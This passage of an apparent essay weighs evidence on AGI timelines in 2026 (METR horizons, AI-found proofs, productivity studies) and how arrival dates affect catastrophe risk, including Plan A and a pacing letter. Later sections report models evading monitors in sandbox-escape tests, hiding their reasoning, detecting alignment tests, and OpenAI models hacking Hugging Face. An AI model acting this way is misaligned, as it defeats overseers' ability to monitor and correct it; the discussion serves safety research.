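A change in the growth rate would matter far more, and there is reason to expect one. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, attributed the fast pace to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than total spending only while it is a small part of the total. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

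### Why a one-year horizon might not be AGI

METR warns that a long horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a job. The human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than of someone who knows the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Horizons also differ greatly between fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

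There is no consensus on what time horizon would be enough to replace AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon would be. Besides completing separate tasks, however long, a company's engineers decide what is worth building and notice when the plan no longer makes sense.

OpenAI has published figures on its agents' performance in its own research, which allow a rough comparison with METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

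If agents complete slightly less than half of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably near three hours. That is about a ninth of METR's 27 hours, though the models and tasks differ. A constant ninefold gap would delay any milestone by about 11 months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is much larger and is growing. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate the horizons METR would have found for the same models at an 80% success rate. They came out 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the best models of 1 September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, against figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. (This is a reconstruction, and its closeness to METR's 27 hours at 50% is a coincidence.)

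Naam addresses the objection that some tasks in a company's records may be impossible. If one task in four fails because someone left out necessary information, the AI can't reach 80% success at any task length, so its 80% horizon is zero however capable it is. The 50% figures are less sensitive to this problem, so the ninefold gap is probably a better guide to how far real work lags behind.

Naam's other finding is stronger evidence against early dates. Between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, the extrapolation to October 2028 applies only to tasks like METR's. But the data cover four months at one company, and the same problem with impossible tasks could hide improvement as well as ability.

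Tests of judgement give similar reasons for caution. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its capabilities index.

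These are failures by current models, and METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The sceptical case depends on the stronger claim that such skills will lag by many years. There is less evidence for that, because few people measured this kind of work before 2026 and there is no long trend to extrapolate.

### Do the proofs of 2026 count as new work?

Demski's 2025 complaint about hidden errors in LLM proofs was soon out of date. In autumn 2026, AI solved several problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades, and in some cases a computer has checked the proof line by line.

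The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps and also speed up the multiplication of whole numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Most experts had believed that *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication, according to a note by the mathematician David Harvey.

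On 24 November OpenAI proved how many operations the Fourier transform needs, to within a constant factor, in the standard linear-circuit model, where each step adds or scales numbers. For *n* data points, about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constant factors, the count for a million data points falls from about 20 million operations to about 4.5 million. Andreas Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

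On the same day OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One was a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) in any number of dimensions. Lean has checked this proof too. The other was an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

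These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that LLMs can't do new work. The AI could not have copied the answers from its training data, because no one had found them, and the multiplication result contradicted what most experts believed. Demski had argued that training on checkable problems lets models exceed what people have written, and the results are good evidence that he was right. Byrnes had conceded that the limit on LLMs' abilities was higher in principle but thought they had made little progress towards it.

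The results also weaken Byrnes's view that LLMs will help find AGI's missing algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, his example of a problem that had long resisted people. If AI can now speed up work on such problems, LLMs could bring AGI closer even if they never become AGI themselves. Byrnes could answer that mathematicians know exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must establish, while nobody can specify what the missing algorithm must do. But researchers could still get feedback by running candidate algorithms and measuring how well they learn.

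Benson-Tilsen's main prediction was about inventing concepts, which is harder to test because a proof can settle a famous question by combining known ideas in a new way. In October OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof, but in their November report Michael Douglas, David Gross and their colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on. That fits Benson-Tilsen's picture of AI drawing on a stock of human ideas, but it is weak support because human proofs also rely on earlier work.

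| Prediction or observation | Whose | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM proofs of new theorems usually hide an error | Demski | Out of date for the leading systems |
| LLMs will help find the missing algorithm only as ordinary tools do | Byrnes | Much less plausible |
| LLMs probably won't do insightful science on their own | Benson-Tilsen | Doubtful in mathematics, open elsewhere |
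| LLMs probably won't invent many concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians | Benson-Tilsen | Open |
| LLMs probably won't match their 2025 performance with 300 times less data | Benson-Tilsen | Untouched by the proofs |
| Reinforcement learning on LLMs won't generalise far beyond easily checked tasks | Ruthenis | Weakened by gains elsewhere, but still standing |

### Is mathematics the right test?

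Erdil, who gives much later dates than Kokotajlo, argued in 2025 that mathematical ability is a poor guide to when AI will transform the economy. In a podcast that spring, Erdil and Barnett discussed a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI finds some easy human skills very hard. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computation and software progress combined to go from the level of an average club chess player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that, so evolution evidently never optimised them for chess. Evolution has probably optimised them much more for skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects or changing a plan when circumstances change, so AI probably has more to catch up on there.

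On this argument, proving theorems is more like chess than like running an office. Erdil preferred to watch revenue, which rises only when customers find AI useful. In 2023 he guessed that leading AI companies might each earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years, and by 2025 he thought that too slow. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was earning at an annual rate of about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, although the figure had barely changed in two months. Revenue has therefore also grown much faster than he first forecast. This gives him a better reason than the proofs do to expect AGI earlier, because he had said in advance that he would treat revenue as evidence.

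### What AI does to programmers' output

If AI were about to automate its own development, programmers who use it should be producing much more. Estimates of the increase vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimates of how much AI speeds up work come from METR's study of software developers, which found them 1.04 to 1.2 times faster with AI. The AI Futures Project notes that METR considers these figures too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The highest estimate comes from Anthropic's staff, who said in April 2026 that AI made them four times faster. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the survey was poorly framed, and past research had shown that people judge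 such effects badly.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment, but it can overstate productivity gains if AI-written code is longer or worse. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

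The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and downloads did not rise to match. A simple model could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster without affecting the rest, releases rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to choose features, test them and deal with users.

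That counts against using coding speed as a measure of overall progress. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the model assumes AI never learns to do the other 64%. Software companies are also limited by how many new products their customers can take in, which is less of a constraint on an AI company improving its own models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a better-controlled test of AI research. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The two models were released about four months apart, and both groups had AI, so the total benefit of AI should be larger. But this was a pilot with one task, and its result was easy to measure by timing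 the script.

AI can help researchers work faster without speeding up overall progress as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expected overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, because people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had more computing power, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from AI.

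METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is the strongest evidence that the gains reach the final product. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as a clear reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. He reasoned that progress sped up even though the supply of research labour had accelerated and the supply of computing power had not, which contradicts economists who think a shortage of chips would cancel the benefit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, much of this argument would fail. Davidson thinks a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

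METR (2026) had earlier evaluated one of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5.2, and saw a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. So far, AI seems to be making researchers considerably more productive without being able to replace them. Forecasters who expect automation in 2027 and those who expect it in the late 2030s could both have predicted this for 2026.

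### Observations that would move each side

People who expect AGI before the 2030s should become less confident if METR's trend slows. At the present rate, the longest horizon should be around 270 hours in November 2027. If it is nearer 100, the doubling time will have been about six months, and at that pace the horizon would reach one year around the end of 2029. They should also become less confident if AI keeps improving on METR's tasks while its success rate on OpenAI's ordinary two-to-four-hour tasks stays close to half. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a long delay would be evidence against early dates even if its models were still setting records in mathematics.

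For those who expect AGI to take decades, the strongest evidence of change would be AI progress on work that no program can score. For example, METR's staff could start using evaluations that an AI designed, or an AI could choose a research direction that experienced researchers had dismissed and turn out to be right. METR's 27-hour figure already exceeds the 8 to 16 hours that would have persuaded one sceptical commenter on Benson-Tilsen's dialogue with Demski. But that figure is for tidy tasks, and the commenter asked for realistic ones, on which OpenAI's agents fall well short.

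Benson-Tilsen distrusts benchmarks, so he would presumably want different evidence. His first prediction would be in doubt if mathematicians began to build on a concept that an AI had introduced, as they once built on the idea of a group. A model that learned as much as today's from a few percent of the data would undermine the claim that LLMs depend on absorbing so much human work. Either could happen within a couple of years, but mathematicians may need longer to decide whether a new concept was worth having.

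## How the arrival date changes the chance of catastrophe

Better evidence about when AGI will arrive would change how much danger some pessimists see and make no difference to others. Much depends on whether they expect the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives at a given time, to be lower for later arrivals. The total risk adds up over every period in which AGI might arrive:

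total risk = sum over all periods of (chance that AGI arrives then × conditional risk if it does)

Clara and Dev are two more invented forecasters, both sure that AGI will come eventually. Clara gives it a 50% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% in the 2030s and 20% later. Dev's figures are 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Conditional risk before 2030, in the 2030s, later | Clara's total | Dev's total | Clara's risk from AGI before 2030 | Dev's risk from AGI before 2030 |
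|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 50%, 35%, 20% | 39.5% | 27.5% | 25% | 5% |
| 20%, 35%, 50% | 30.5% | 42.5% | 10% | 2% |

If the conditional risk is 90% whenever AGI arrives, Clara and Dev face the same total risk, and the date affects only when the disaster would happen. This is roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's view, as long as developers use methods like today's. If the conditional risk falls from 50% to 20% with later arrival, Clara's total is 12 points higher than Dev's, so the date also affects whether the disaster happens. In the last row, later AGI is more dangerous, so Dev's total is higher.

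The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the value of delay. Suppose a policy moves ten percentage points of Clara's probability of AGI arriving from before 2030 to the 2030s. If the conditional risk of catastrophe falls from 50% to 35% between those periods, Clara's total risk drops by 1.5 points. If it is 90% in both, the total stays the same, and the policy only gives everyone some extra years of life, which is still worth a good deal.

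Whether later AGI is safer depends on whether people use the extra time and on why AGI is late. A treaty that holds AGI back could give researchers years to study nearly finished systems. But if AGI is late because nobody has found the right algorithm, researchers may have no relevant systems to study until shortly before it arrives.

### Why an early arrival could be more dangerous

An early AGI would leave less time for alignment research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that getting a mind smarter than its creators to share their values would obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year. He expects developers to need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures also make development slower and more expensive.

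How much an extra year helps depends on when it comes. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among arguments against a slowdown, the claim that safety work goes best just before dangerous AI exists. Nick, a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), similarly thought that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now help the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might decide the outcome. On this view, Dev's later dates are reassuring only if they bring more time in which AI is good enough to learn from and still weak enough to control.

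Some preparation for AGI takes years, however capable AI becomes. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Fields like this grow faster as they get larger, so an early AGI would arrive before their most productive years.

Governments would also have less time. Ord used Kokotajlo's published forecast to calculate a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive under the current US president and a 35% chance under the next. In 2028 the leading companies and main technologies would probably be much the same as now. By 2035 unemployment might be above 10%, and the public might demand regulation that looks impossible today.

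But the 2035 Ord describes could also be worse for safety. By then, people who had warned about AI might have lost influence after years without a disaster. American limits on chip exports might have pushed China to build a better chip industry, and China might have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's advanced chips are made. Seven extra years would change the political situation, but nobody knows whether for better or worse.

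Early dates are similarly linked to racing. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in August the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put the best Chinese models about seven months behind. A country with a seven-month lead can't spend three years on safety without losing that lead, unless its rival slows down too. Waiting doesn't obviously help, because the gap could shrink. Racing also depends on when people expect AGI, so a company that expects its competitors to reach it in two years has a reason to cut corners even if AGI is twenty years away.

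### Why an early arrival could be safer

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. One reason was spare computing power, or "overhang". If developers own far more chips than they need when they work out how to automate AI research, they can run enormous numbers of automated researchers at once, and progress jumps. If AGI comes early, they have fewer chips, so progress should be more gradual. Altman also thought an early arrival would make coordination easier.

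Short timelines now look quite likely, but a slow takeoff doesn't. OpenAI said in July 2026 that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman's argument also requires the stock of chips to be small when AI research is automated, and companies including OpenAI have spent heavily to make it large. An overhang of computing power has built up even though no one paused development. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), the policy analyst Samuel Hammond notes that recent abilities came mostly from training on older data centres, while vastly more computing power is about to come online.

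The argument still counts against some pauses. Kokotajlo accepts that if developers paused just before automating research and the agreement later collapsed, they might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If each further doubling had the same effect, which is doubtful, ten times as much computing power would double the pace, shortening a one-year takeoff to six months, and a hundred times as much would roughly quadruple it, shortening the takeoff to about three months.

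This could make a pause do more harm than good, depending on what each month is worth. Suppose a three-year pause shortens the takeoff from twelve months to six. People gain 36 months with weaker AI and lose six months with AI close to the dangerous level. The pause does harm only if each lost month is worth more than six of the months gained. That might have been true of a pause at GPT-2, but it is less plausible today because agents can help with alignment research.

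The overhang would be worst if AGI came late for the reason Byrnes gives, that researchers haven't yet found the right learning algorithm. Chips would keep accumulating while they looked. Someone with Byrnes's views can therefore expect AGI later than Kokotajlo does without expecting it to be safer.

An early AGI would also probably be an LLM, a kind of AI that researchers have studied for years. LLMs often work through a problem in writing before they act, so another AI or a person can read the reasoning and look for bad intentions. An unfamiliar kind of AI might not produce reasoning that can be read this way.

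That advantage is fading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour there less informative.

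In May, AISI predicted that oversight would become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties monitors rely on were weakening faster than they had anticipated. AISI also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. An AGI that arrives in 2028 could be an LLM and still be much harder to read than the LLMs of 2025. Slower development might preserve readable reasoning, because companies under less pressure could give up some performance to keep it.

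Another advantage of an early date is that dangerous AI would still need huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers may one day be enough. Countries could then no longer verify an agreement, because anyone might be hiding a suitable machine. A later date also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to prevent. Alexander, who wrote the piece, thinks these risks limit a sensible delay to decades but don't justify going at full speed.

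### Does one belief lead to the other?

If AGI is near, people have less time to solve alignment, so they are less likely to solve it. People sometimes reason in reverse, that AGI must be near because alignment is hard. This does not follow, since the difficulty of alignment does not make AGI easier to build.

Some evidence, such as the July hacking by OpenAI's models, can still change both beliefs at once. Someone who reacted by expecting AGI sooner and fearing it more would not have made a mistake, as long as they didn't then count the greater fear as another reason to expect AGI soon.

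Difficulty with alignment could delay AGI, which is why Halstead named it as a possible bottleneck for the Automated Coder. If an AI does a job in 5% of the time a person needs, but someone must spend another 10% checking it for mistakes and cheating, the job takes 15% of the original time, a speed-up of a little under sevenfold. Even if the AI were instantaneous, the checking would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

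Halstead noted that such problems have already limited how much AI has helped, so today's trends should include their effect. The problems would slow the trends further only if they came to matter more. Misalignment has already slowed at least one developer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI was deliberately holding back development after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

This link is less reassuring than it sounds, because the kind of misalignment that pessimists fear most would not cause delays. Companies lose money when an agent ignores instructions, so they have good reason to fix the failures they notice. But an AI that behaved perfectly until it was able to take over would do excellent work until then and show no failures to fix.

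It is also doubtful that belief in doom biases people towards early dates, though some frightened people probably do pay more attention to news of fast progress. Dates and risk were only weakly correlated in the summit survey (−0.25), and there are clear counterexamples. Benson-Tilsen is about as pessimistic as anyone and expects a long wait. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks good choices can make the risks very small.

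Ord better explains why worried people seem to expect AGI so soon. They talk about early dates because an early AGI would matter so much and the world would be so unprepared for it, not necessarily because they think those dates are the most likely. Listeners mistake the emphasis for a forecast. Bias can also work in the opposite direction, and Ord worries that ministers who hear that experts are uncertain will choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year might likewise plan as if it won't erupt.

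### A decade under Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, makes the most detailed case for delay. It is a year-by-year story like *AI 2027*, but it recommends a policy instead of making a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if nobody intervened, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. The 2030 date was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, though Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he expected superintelligence sooner.

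*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the stages. In 2029 the two countries declare where their AI chips are, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Research starts again in 2030, with nearly all of it public. In 2035 AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable and spend the next five years on alignment before going on to superintelligence.

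AIs would do most of that work in sealed data centres, watched by people and by AIs from other companies and countries. Alexander says the plan initially relies on containing the AIs rather than trusting them. He thinks containment would work for human-level AI but not for superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people.

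The benefit of pausing at expert level depends on honest alignment research from AIs that nobody yet knows how to align, as does Christiano's hope for AI help with that research. Sceptics think that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to use for it. If they are right, the pause would help much less than its proponents hope.

To address the overhang, China would build its new data centres in Canada under the plan, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines to keep the other from seizing them, leaving both with about as much computing power as before the deal. Algorithms can't be destroyed this way, so regulators would steer companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms. Critics reply that open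 research might still lead someone to an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, which is the danger Byrnes describes.

The delay isn't meant to last indefinitely either. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Alexander estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous level.

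Lifland estimated how the plan compares with the alternatives if the government adopts each one in early 2029. Hamamoto reports his medians.

| Plan | Time from Automated Coder to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Regulation within the United States | About 1.5 years | 45% |
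| Sabotage of China's AI programme | About 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Plan A | About 6 years | 72% |

Lifland is confident that Plan A is much better than the others listed here, but he isn't confident in the exact numbers. Even so, he evidently cares a great deal about what developers do with the time, as well as how much they get. Between the first two rows, the takeoff lengthens by only about five weeks, but the chance of avoiding takeover rises by 15 points. Sabotage gives developers at least half a year more than domestic regulation does, but raises that chance by only five points. Plan A's openness and inspections presumably account for some of its advantage.

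Even with Plan A, Lifland gives a 28% chance of takeover, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Five of the authors give a 3% to 15% chance that Plan A will happen and a 25% to 50% chance of a race. Plan A may also start too late. The AI Futures Project's November forecast has AI taking over AI research in 2027, two years before the agreement in the story. Kokotajlo has said he possibly regrets having so little happen before the deal with China, and he now thinks serious domestic regulation would make such a deal easier to reach.

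### An open letter and a six-week delay

Three weeks after Plan A came out, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which would make it possible to slow down later. They did not call for a slowdown now. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

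The signers had different ideas about how to use the time. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wants only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gives about a 40% chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction. Among other things, Thomas wants time for researchers to get much better at seeing inside AI models, for independent auditors to gain experience, and for powerful AIs to work on ambitious alignment projects.

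Soares thought the letter was too soft. He pointed out that if some engineers gave a bridge a 2% to 20% chance of collapse and others gave it more than 90%, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the letter would be any use against a superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, also went further than the signers, arguing that nobody at a leading company should be making AI more capable. He thinks one company stopping would make it easier for others to follow, contrary to the usual view that stopping alone only hands the lead to a rival.

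Amodei took some small steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the company's alignment work. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race this close.

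Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run should benefit from six more weeks of improvements when it starts. Both men could be right, since a delay can cost a company substantial sales and barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

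Waiting before using a new model for research does more, because each new model helps build the next. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

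These are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the estimate for the longer wait is very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level, so the waits would total twelve weeks at most. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop.

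If the conditional risk drops by 15 percentage points over about six and a half years, as Clara estimates, a delay of two or three days lowers it by around 0.016 points, which is a 1-in-6,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is negligible as a safety plan, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, it is equivalent to saving more than a million lives on average. The calculation assumes that each day of delay lowers the risk equally. The delay may do more good by making the model harder to steal, which the calculation leaves out.

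### How much time would be enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the conditional risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, and so is not fixed. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, but he wants development slowed enough to steer it safely.

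Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei assumes this will remain true without arguing for it. The AI Futures Project has the same objection. Its members don't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, so they think making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far too short for that, so they want an international agreement, whereas Amodei relies mostly on domestic law.

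| Who | How long | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Weeks or months between models | Testing, security and better alignment of each model |
| Christiano | Six to twelve months without better training algorithms | Fixing companies' security |
| AI Futures Project | About a decade, or longer if necessary | Getting trustworthy help from expert-level AIs and solving alignment with it |
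| Byrnes | However long the missing algorithm takes to find | Working out how to align brain-like AI before it exists |
| Benson-Tilsen | Decades | Making people intelligent enough to solve alignment |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A halt with no set end | Keeping everyone alive, and perhaps making people more intelligent |

People who ask for less time generally think today's alignment methods are closer to working. They also need less cooperation from other companies and countries, so they are more likely to get the time they ask for. Benson-Tilsen's projects would take decades even with plenty of funding, so someone who shares his view of alignment but expects AGI in 2028 would need AI development to halt for any of that work to help.

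Amodei says he would stop if he came to think that AI couldn't be built safely. Plan A says the same, and lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Both would need some way to tell whether AI can be built safely. If a misaligned AI can behave well in every test, a successful pause could look the same from outside as a wasted one, and the pressure to end either would grow every year.
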